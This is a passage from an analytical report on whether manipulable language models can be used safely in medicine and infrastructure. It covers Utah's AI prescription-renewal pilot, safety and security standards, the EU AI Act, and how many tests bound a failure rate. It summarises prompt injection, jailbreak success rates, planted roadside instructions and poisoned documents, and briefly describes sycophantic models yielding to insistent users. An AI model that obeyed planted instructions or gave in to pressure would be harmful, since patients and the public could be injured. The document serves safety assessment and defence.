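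The benefits are uncertain too. Doctronic and the state cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. That number includes people who can't afford the drugs or choose not to take them, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. In its spring update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

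### Liability and widening scope

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, took neither side. She argued that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many patients struggle to reach a doctor and many long-term prescriptions rarely change. Her two main concerns were who pays when the system injures a patient and how far such systems will spread.

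A physician who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company like Doctronic carries the same responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them a case. The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, but the state's licensing division also promised not to discipline physicians merely because their names appear on renewals that the AI issued. The AI office tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

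Doctronic's terms of service were a further obstacle. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office found these clauses four months into the public pilot and proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now reports that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or self-insure. A manipulated renewal might still be harder to litigate than an ordinary mistake, because the company could blame whoever misled the system.

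Mello uses "scope creep" to mean that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it received at first. Utah has so far tightened Doctronic's permissions, removing two drugs and requiring more reviewed prescriptions. But the programme around it has grown quickly. In April 2026 Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric drugs under tighter limits, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. In October it added three more pilots and brought in outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

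One of the October pilots gives an AI system much more authority than Doctronic has. Nolla Health's app assesses acne from a photo of the patient's face and prescribes a treatment that no doctor has previously ordered for that patient. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10 per cent each month. Another pilot, from Expect Fitness, uses AI to draft pelvic floor exercise plans, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

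This differs somewhat from the scope creep Mello described, because each company needed its own agreement and the medical board saw Nolla's plan before approval. The state has also kept the stakes low by limiting Nolla to eight creams and gels and excluding pregnant patients and anyone under 18. The AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is close to asking about the worst thing a system is permitted to do. Even so, Utah went from letting AI renew a doctor's prescription to letting it write a new one in about ten months, without publishing any test of how well the first system resists manipulation.

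Some critics, including the physician Eric Bressman, reject the approach itself. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls it "a flawed regulatory playbook" and wants common standards for AI systems that do a clinician's work, similar to the licensing of doctors. Such standards could include a test of resistance to manipulation, which Doctronic's agreement does not require.

### The pilot at the end of 2026

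The 12 months ended in late October 2026. The AI office may extend the pilot, but the extension isn't automatic. In late November, the Utah Department of Commerce's list of AI announcements included the October pilots but nothing about extending or ending Doctronic's. There also appears to be no public announcement that any group of drugs has left Phase One, so it is unclear whether the AI has ever sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician's prior approval.

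Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of the renewal system. The AI office says that independent auditors stress-test the safeguards of its newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients, but it has not published results for Doctronic. Testers could easily check Pavelle's claim about doses by taking the model's place, as in *Bounded Agents*, and requesting a doubled dose or an unlisted drug with the pharmacy connection switched off. To find out whether the system would renew apixaban for the man with the bruises, they would have to pose as patients and try to persuade the model to approve the renewal despite its own questions.

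## What existing safety and security standards require

Bressman wants common standards for medical AI, and engineers already have similar standards for other equipment that can kill people. Functional safety standards limit how often the equipment may fail, while security standards grade it by the kind of attacker it can withstand. Both kinds are hard to use for assessing a language model that people can manipulate.

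### Limits on failure rates

*IEC 61508*, the general standard for functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). If a protective device has to act no more than once a year, the level limits the chance that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The figures in the table come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

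| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The boiler's safety system cuts off the fuel at 60 bar. If the pressure reaches that level once every ten years and the system fails one time in 100, the weakest performance SIL 2 allows, the boiler will go over its limit about once every 1,000 years.

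These rates apply to random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out, but engineers know how often relays of that type fail, and fitting two reduces the risk. A design fault, such as a programmer entering 600 bar instead of 60, makes every copy of the safety system fail every time, so adding a second copy won't help. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for avoiding design faults, such as reviews and tests, instead of setting a failure rate for them. These methods become stricter at higher SILs. To reach a given SIL, equipment has to meet both the failure rate for random hardware failures and the requirements for avoiding design faults.

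Susceptibility to manipulation resembles a design fault, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others. But the methods that standards prescribe for design faults assume that engineers can write down what the software should do and inspect how it does it, and nobody can inspect billions of weights in this way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes by whether engineers have methods to show that it is safe enough. A language model that makes safety decisions would probably belong in the third class, for which engineers have no adequate methods.

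An attack success rate differs from a relay's failure rate because it depends on an attacker, who chooses when to try and what to say, as well as on the model. The same model can therefore fall within SIL 2, within SIL 1 or outside both, depending on how many attempts attackers make and how often. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on the first attempt 0.2 per cent of the time, which is within the SIL 2 range for a device that rarely has to act. Within 15 attempts they succeeded 2 per cent of the time, which is within the SIL 1 range for such a device. If a public system received one attempt every hour and 0.2 per cent succeeded, it would fail about 0.002 times an hour, 200 times the highest hourly rate SIL 1 allows.

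Manipulation can weaken even a safety system that reads no text. Suppose a language model sets a boiler's target pressure, and someone can get it to push the boiler past its 60 bar limit every day. The safety system's failure figure of 1 in 100 is based on yearly testing, which means a hidden fault lasts six months on average. With 0.02 faults a year, the system is out of action 1 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). If the pressure reaches the limit once in ten years, the boiler has one accident in 1,000 years. If it reaches the limit every day, each hidden fault leads to an accident within a day, so the boiler has 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years, although nobody has touched the safety system. The plant would need a separate limit on the target pressure to get back to the original accident rate.

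IEC 61508 briefly addresses attackers. Its 2010 edition calls for engineers to analyse security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and refers them to IEC 62443 for guidance.

### Levels of attacker

*IEC 62443* is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It defines four security levels. According to the IEC, each level corresponds to a required set of countermeasures. Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, describes the attacker at each level in a manual page titled *IEC 62443 Standard*.

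| Level | Typical source of the threat | Skills | Means | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Someone who makes a mistake | None | Unintentional | One person |
| SL2 | Criminal or hacker | General | Simple | One person working alone |
| SL3 | Political hacker or terrorist | Specific to industrial control systems | Sophisticated attack | A group |
| SL4 | State | Specific to industrial control systems | Sophisticated campaign | Teams from several disciplines |

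This scale works reasonably well for a network. An attacker who wants to reprogram a pump controller has to get through a firewall and understand the equipment, and most people can't. But a language model accepts sentences from anyone allowed to talk to it. Finding a new jailbreak may take an expert hours, but repeating a published one takes no skill, so a model that withstood an SL3 attacker might fail against an SL2 attacker once a new jailbreak is published. A sycophantic model might not even withstand SL1, because an operator who is wrong about a valve could get it to agree by insisting.

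PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* makes the broader objection that a company can't easily compare levels based on attackers with its other risks. Many companies instead use levels based on consequences, the lowest being a nuisance alarm. That approach suits language models better, because it is easier to establish the worst thing a system is permitted to do than the cleverest thing someone might say to it.

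IEC 62443 remains useful for the equipment around the model. It requires engineers to divide a plant into zones and control communication between them. A waterworks could use this to prevent an AI office assistant from sending commands to the dosing pump, whatever anyone says to the assistant.

### Road vehicles

Car makers work with several standards, which treat a misleading road sign differently depending on who put it up. The table shows how each standard would treat a sign that someone plants to send a car down a closed road.

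| Standard | Main subject | The planted sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Outside its scope, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Cars that work as designed but whose design can't cope with a situation | Outside its scope if the deception is deliberate |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors and inadequate outputs of AI components | The wrong output matters, but protection from attackers is mainly a matter for ISO/SAE 21434 |
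| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks on a vehicle's electronics | Within its scope if the manufacturer treats the sign as an attack |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for a vehicle without a human driver | The safety case has to cover security, but no pass mark applies |

In one of the edited photographs that Chang and colleagues used, a car turned right because of an instruction on a roadside billboard. If an advertiser put up the billboard with no thought of self-driving cars, the error is a design weakness and falls under ISO 21448, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate interference with how the system works. If a vandal put up the same billboard to misdirect cars, the error is a security problem, even though the car receives the same image. If a manufacturer's safety and security teams work separately, each could leave the billboard to the other.

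ISO/SAE 21434 has the most developed method for assessing deliberate attacks. Engineers describe the harm an attack could do and rate its severity. They then estimate how feasible the attack is from the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment it requires. An attack with a printed sign needs hardly any equipment and, in the tests by Ling and colleagues, needed no access to the vehicle's software. Opportunity is more limited, because the signs worked much better at one metre than at five. Engineers combine severity and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

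Under this process, a manufacturer could keep a language model that people can mislead, but it would have to add other safeguards, such as lidar and a map of closed roads, and explain why they are enough. The feasibility rating might need to change as soon as someone publishes a better attack. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for manufacturers to keep watching for new threats after the car goes on sale.

### Medical devices and aircraft

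ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, addresses deliberate attacks more clearly than the vehicle safety standards do. Its 2019 edition covers the security of data and systems, and its definition of foreseeable misuse includes intentional misuse. The maker of a device that advises on doses would therefore have to consider a patient who insists on a higher dose and an outsider who plants a false note.

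Under the standard, a maker controlling such risks should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. Removing the model's ability to change a dose therefore ranks above a manipulation filter, which ranks above a notice telling patients to check the answer. The maker, not the standard, sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and a risk that exceeds them may still be acceptable if the medical benefits outweigh it.

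The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) June 2025 guidance on device cybersecurity has manufacturers assess how exploitable a weakness is rather than predict how often someone will exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to what attackers will do next. This reasoning comes close to explaining why functional safety figures don't suit manipulation. The guidance recommends threat models and penetration tests, in which testers attack the device. US law also requires makers of connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, so the FDA could refuse to clear a device whose manipulation would be dangerous.

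The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in devices addresses altered inputs more directly. Among the threats a manufacturer should consider, it lists *model evasion*, in which someone crafts an input to make a model give a wrong answer. Its examples concern classification, such as an altered scan, but a false sentence in a discharge note also fits the description. Neither document sets a maximum success rate for attacks. Both apply only to medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one if its developer doesn't sell it for a medical purpose. The chatbots in the South Korean thalidomide experiment were of this kind.

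Under a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, applicants would identify the security threats that machine learning introduces and address those that could affect safety. The agency's November 2025 proposals are not yet requirements, and the general duty to deal with AI-specific threats does not specify how well a cockpit assistant must resist a persuasive message.

### The EU AI Act

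Unlike most standards, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties and changed which systems they cover. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Use | How the high-risk requirements apply | From |
|---|---|---|
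| Safety components in road traffic management or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment of emergency calls and triage of emergency patients | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment, if AI is the device or a safety component of it | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through machinery rules that must reflect them | By 2 August 2028 |
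| Cars and aircraft | Through sector rules that must take them into account | When regulators adopt those rules |

The Act's wording is weakest for cars and aircraft. *Article 108* requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, and *Article 109* sets the same duty for vehicle rules. A regulator could take a requirement into account and still write something milder. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), attributes the postponement for systems such as those in infrastructure mainly to technical standards arriving late.

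Systems already on sale may escape the requirements for much longer. If a company sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rule makes some sense for a pressure gauge, but a language model with an unchanged design can become less safe as people discover new ways to manipulate it. If the company changes the design significantly to make it safer, the new version has to comply. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include those at many municipal waterworks, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

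#### Which systems are safety components

A *safety component* is meant to prevent or reduce a danger, or would endanger people if it failed. The omnibus excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance and convenience, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The definition doesn't mention manipulation. A model that follows a planted instruction is working as built, so a company could argue that it hasn't malfunctioned. That argument seems weak, since the output is still wrong and dangerous, but the text doesn't settle the question.

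The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, lists as a safety component a tool that translates between a transport control centre and its drivers. It is one of the few listed components that handle conversation. The page also lists AI that adjusts traffic lights or detects unusual patterns in a power grid and supports decisions about shutdowns. It excludes tools that help staff use a technical manual and systems that warn grid operators of a coming power cut. Pacific Gas and Electric's document search tool at Diablo Canyon would probably also be outside the high-risk category if it were in Europe.

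An agent that ranks alarms for a grid operator is harder to classify. It supports decisions about critical functions, as does the system that detects unusual patterns. But it only adds to the information an operator has, which is the Commission's reason for excluding the power cut warnings. The exclusion relies on the operator to catch a bad recommendation, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that this will happen. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route into the high-risk category for infrastructure as narrow.

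#### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three. It deals with manipulation in two separate paragraphs:

1. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people.
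2. It must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

Indirect prompt injection fits the second paragraph well, because someone who hides an instruction in a waterworks' maintenance log is an outsider exploiting a weakness. Sycophancy fits the first, because an operator who insists on a wrong dose is interacting with the system without attacking it. A jailbreak by an authorised user is harder to classify. A patient with a valid account is not obviously an unauthorised third party, even if he is trying to get a drug he shouldn't have. Arguably he has no authority to change the rules, or the first paragraph covers him anyway, but courts may have to decide.

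The provider also has to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require it to declare an attack success rate. A hospital could learn that a system is 97 per cent accurate without learning how often attempts to manipulate it succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and the language of machine learning research. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, which suggests that the law was written before these measurements were available.

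### Whether any of the rules is a ban

These rules require someone to identify and control the risk of manipulation, but none of them disqualifies a model simply because people can manipulate it. This is closer to the position of those who defend bounded use, although two provisions come nearer to a ban.

The software part of IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition, marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and an engineer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. The entry covers one narrow technique, predates large language models, and does not concern manipulation.

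The second is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement applies where relevant and on the basis of a risk assessment. A regulator would therefore be more likely to ask whether an attacker could do damage with the finished product, including its external safeguards, than to read the requirement literally, which could exclude every language model because of prompt injection. The Act doesn't cover medical devices and cars, so the interpretation matters mainly for infrastructure. It has become more important since the omnibus, under which a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

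The burden of proof may exclude more systems than any explicit rule does. An engineer who wants to give a language model control of a boiler's emergency shutdown has to show that the model meets a safety integrity level (SIL), and no accepted method exists for showing that. The engineer can instead leave the shutdown to conventional equipment, which the standards were written for, and claim no safety benefit from the model. The model can then stay in the plant if that equipment can keep the boiler safe whatever the model does. This design also follows the advice of CISA and its partner agencies to keep language models out of safety decisions.

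That solution isn't available when the model's answer is itself the dangerous output, as in open-ended diagnosis. The manufacturer would then have to show that the model resists manipulation well enough, and no standard in use specifies how much resistance is enough.

### The missing threshold

The nearest thing to such a specification is a draft European standard for AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, wrote it to support Article 15. Once the EU formally recognises a standard of this kind, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

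CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the right subjects for a standard on manipulation. It has clauses on the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria, and it lists events in a system's life that should trigger new tests. According to its scope, which the German standards body DIN published in *Artificial intelligence*, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate.

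The draft, however, covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in a single clause of no more than about a page. It gives data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, separate instructions for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. The clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with parts of four other clauses, so it can hardly contain thresholds for different uses, such as medical advice and traffic control. It probably leaves each provider to set its own thresholds.

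The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from Luxembourg, still shows the standard as under development, although the companion standard on quality management is finished. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up this work by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The draft contains no threshold for manipulation, and the first edition may be published without one even if commenters objected.

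Legal scholarship doesn't supply a numerical threshold either. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for whether risk controls are appropriate and criteria for adjusting them to the risk. A court could use such tests to judge whether a company acted reasonably, but they don't let an engineer determine whether an attack success rate of 2 per cent is low enough.

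The lack of a threshold matters most for infrastructure. A provider of a high-risk system for a waterworks generally assesses its own compliance with the AI Act. If the standard also lets the provider choose the acceptance criteria, the same company will design the test, set the pass mark and decide whether its system has passed. An outside assessor will review a medical device, but will have no agreed threshold to apply.

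A single number might not be the best remedy, because attacks improve faster than committees revise standards. A limit of 1 per cent that looked strict when adopted could mean little two years later. A standard could instead prescribe a procedure, as IEC 61508 does for design faults. It might specify the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the harms that count, and require a new test whenever the model changes. It would still need a pass mark, which would have to depend on what the system can do. Two per cent might be acceptable for an assistant that can only delay a maintenance job, but far too high for one that can turn off a town's water.

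## What evidence would justify using a system that can be manipulated

No system is free of risk, so an organisation setting a pass mark for an AI system needs to compare it with what would happen without it. A doctor might do the job, simpler software might, or nobody might. For a patient in Utah whose tablets are running out, the alternative to having an AI renew the prescription may be a doctor who approves a queue of requests with little individual review.

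The comparison has to cover ordinary mistakes as well as manipulation. Let a be the share of encounters in which someone attempts manipulation, e the chance of a harmful decision when nobody does, and s the chance when somebody does:

harmful decisions per encounter = (1 − a) × e + a × s

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system makes a harmful decision in 0.5 per cent of ordinary cases and 50 per cent of cases where someone attempts manipulation, and that the staff it would replace do so in 1 per cent and 20 per cent. If nobody attempts manipulation, the AI makes half as many harmful decisions as the staff. The two rates are equal when about 1.6 per cent of cases include an attempt, and above that the staff are safer. Most published tests measure only how often manipulation of the AI succeeds. An organisation also needs to know how often the AI makes harmful decisions in ordinary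 cases, both rates for its staff, and what share of cases include an attempt. It has to allow for more attempts once people learn that the AI is easier to manipulate.

### How easily people manipulate professionals

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors to 152 American doctors. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. In 298 visits, the actors described symptoms of either major depression or adjustment disorder, which is distress after a stressful event and often doesn't call for drugs. Some asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, some for medication in general, and the rest made no request. The table shows how often the doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

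| Actor's request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% |
| A particular brand | 53% | 55% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |

Each percentage comes from only about 50 visits, so it could be out by 10 points or more, but chance can't explain a rise from 10 to 55 per cent. The doctors suspected an actor in just 13 per cent of visits. According to *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, requests also made doctors more likely to record a mental health diagnosis. For adjustment disorder, the share rose from 18 to 50 per cent. The requests therefore changed the medical record as well as the prescription, and later doctors or an AI system would rely on that record.

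Yielding to patients also did some good. Kravitz and colleagues counted how many of the actors portraying major depression got at least minimally acceptable care, meaning an antidepressant, a referral or a follow-up within two weeks. The share was 56 per cent among those who asked for nothing and 98 per cent among those who asked for medication in general. A doctor who never yielded to patients would have left more depressed people without acceptable care. An AI system that ignored insistent patients would have the same fault, so showing that a system rarely gives in isn't enough to show that it is safe.

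Doctors also give in to requests for opioids. McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Do patient medication requests affect primary care physician prescribing*, showed 192 doctors videos of patients, half of whom had symptoms of sciatica. When the patient asked for oxycodone, 19.8 per cent of the doctors said they would prescribe it, compared with 1 per cent when the patient asked only for something for the pain. Doctors might be more careful with a real prescription. But at the study's rate, a patient who asked ten doctors for oxycodone would have about an 89 per cent chance of getting it from at least one, if the doctors decided independently.

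Hospital staff also fall for phishing, emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian health system in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The employer sent them simulated phishing emails for eight months. In a typical campaign 10 per cent clicked on the link, but over 30 per cent did so when sent the most tempting emails. More than 56 per cent of the staff clicked at least once, about what we would expect if everyone had a 10 per cent chance of clicking each month, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless people.

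Training made little difference when Ho and colleagues randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to none. The trained groups' average failure rate was only 2 per cent lower, and over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* reports a more hopeful result. Staff clicked on almost one in seven simulated phishing emails, but the odds fell as institutions ran more campaigns. The randomised trial is better evidence about training, because clicks can also fall when later emails are less tempting.

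Attackers can adapt to people too. In Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues' *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (2022), staff at an Italian hospital were much more likely to act on an email written for their hospital than on a generic one. Hospitals still employ people despite this risk, but they filter email, restrict what each account can do and require a second proof of identity. The last two safeguards still work after someone has clicked.

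These rates are lower than the 94.4 per cent attack success rate in the South Korean medical dialogues, but the tests were very different. The actors only asked for a drug, whereas the Korean researchers altered patients' messages and sometimes cited invented guidelines. Nobody appears to have sent the same test patients, with the same requests, to both doctors and a chatbot. A health service that wanted to replace doctors with a chatbot could run that trial, which would be more useful than comparing rates from unrelated experiments.

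### Differences that matter and what an organisation can do about them

Critics of the comparison reply that an attacker can copy one working attack to every instance of a model. Suppose a trick has a 5 per cent chance of working on any one doctor. If someone tries it on 1,000 doctors who react independently, it will fool about 50, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. Now suppose 1,000 clinics use the same model, and the trick has a 5 per cent chance of working on it. The average is still 50 clinics, but there is a 95 per cent chance that the trick fools none of them and a 5 per cent chance that it fools them all. Emergency services might cope with 50 poisoned patients in a night but not with 1,000. Real models vary their replies, so the split would be less extreme, but many clinics could still fail at once.

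The deploying organisation can limit this danger, though not remove it, by capping the total number of actions per hour across all sites and having software stop the whole system when requests suddenly look alike. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer's fix can reach every clinic in a day, whereas months of phishing training barely changed what the Californian staff did.

The second reply is that an attacker can retry much faster with a chatbot, since sending it ten messages takes minutes and visiting ten doctors takes days. Identity checks, limits on attempts and bans slow attackers down, but they do little against someone who plants text where many assistants will read it.

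The third is that a model bears no personal liability, since it can't pay damages or lose a licence. Liability probably does more to discourage bribery and carelessness than to help people resist persuasion, since the doctors in the antidepressant trial had licences to lose and still gave in. It also gives injured patients someone to claim against. An organisation can take on most of this liability by accepting responsibility for the system's decisions, buying insurance and dropping waivers like the one in Doctronic's terms of service.

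Copying is therefore the strongest objection to AI. Easy retries are a serious objection for public services with anonymous users, but much less so for a system whose users the organisation knows. The lack of liability is mainly a problem when no company will accept liability for the system.

### What tests without a failure can prove

An organisation that has chosen its pass mark needs to know how much testing would show that the system meets it. Suppose each test has the same chance p of failure, and the result of one test doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean result is the one for which e^(−pn) = 0.05. This gives pn = 3.0, so

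95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The first row applies to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave no seriously harmful answers to the 64 poisoned documents in MPIB. Their true rates on such documents might be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 4 per cent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, or 1.9 per cent for 250 tests. If the developers fix the cause of the failure, they have a new system and need new tests.

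The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. The automated judge that Goel and colleagues used passed 17 per cent of the bad answers in one trial. With such a judge, the bound after 250 tests without a recorded failure would be about 1.4 per cent instead of 1.2. Human reviewers may be more accurate, but a doctor marking one answer a minute would need 500 hours to mark 30,000.

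Testing takes far too long for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli worked this out at NASA for aircraft controls and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running a single copy of such a system would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

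The time depends on how often the system makes a decision. The next table gives the expected test time for the same requirement if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

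A language model that makes one decision a day for each patient is closer to the bottom of the table than a flight controller is. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The row for one input a day involves over 400 million tests, which would take a doctor almost 800 years to check at one answer a minute, day and night.

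Developers can't avoid the problem by fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent over its first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered someone who knows nothing about a system's failure rate beforehand and then watches it run for a time t without a failure. The chance that it will run for a further time T without one is about

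t / (t + T)

After one year without failure, the chance of another is therefore only 50 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident of a year without failure, the observer would need to have seen 99 of them. Littlewood and Strigini accept that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, can support a stronger claim, but not one strong enough for the most critical systems.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should still try to measure software reliability. In British safety practice, engineers are expected to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and he thinks reliability figures help to show that they have done so. He claims that engineers can obtain such figures in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with the older papers, which concern extremely low failure rates.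 A hospital can run enough tests to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 decisions of a given kind, but not enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion.

An organisation can multiply the failure rates of a model and the software that checks it only if the two fail independently. If each passes 300 tests, the upper bound on each failure rate is 1 per cent, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. To claim 1 in 10,000 without assuming independence, testers need about 30,000 runs of the model and its check together without a failure.

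### Why the bound fails against attackers and after updates

The 3/n rule applies only if the tests resemble the inputs the system will later receive, and an attacker chooses those inputs. Suppose one message in 10,000 makes a system fail. A tester who tries 250 random messages will usually see no failures and report an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the failure rate. But an attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly, and the system will fail almost every time.

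Organisations therefore also need red teams that adapt their attacks as they go. The most useful results are how long a team needed, what access it had and what it achieved. Counting each team, rather than each message, as one trial gives a rough upper bound on the success rate. If ten separate teams all fail to break a system, up to 26 per cent of similar teams might still succeed. That figure holds only for attackers with the same skill, time and knowledge of published attacks, and thousands more messages from the same ten teams wouldn't lower it.

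If a hospital runs 30,000 tests without a failure on Monday and the vendor replaces the model on Tuesday, the bound describes a model the hospital no longer uses. The new model may be better, but the old results can't establish that. Changing a setting can matter just as much. When Cisco turned on Grok's reasoning mode, the failure rate in conversations halved.

Vendors may cite their record with other customers. Millions of trouble-free conversations are useful evidence if they involved the same version, similar users and the same permissions, and if somebody would have noticed a failure. They don't show much about whether the system can resist attacks if nobody had a reason to attack it.

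### A safety case for the ward assistant

Tests of the model go out of date quickly, so a convincing safety case should depend on them as little as possible. The redesigned painkiller assistant is narrow enough to try this on, because the model only chooses when to request doses that a doctor has ordered and the cabinet allows. Suppose the hospital wants a model for a 30-patient ward because nurses' notes contain information a timer can't use, such as that a patient has physiotherapy at ten or has fallen asleep.

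| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The worst permitted act is tolerable | A list of everything the assistant can do to one patient or to all 30 at once, with a doctor's and a pharmacist's judgement of each act | A patient for whom a permitted or missing dose is dangerous |
| The cabinet's checks hold when an attacker controls the model | Forbidden requests sent directly from the assistant's account, and an inspection of the cabinet's rules | One forbidden request that opens the cabinet, or any way for the assistant to change an order |
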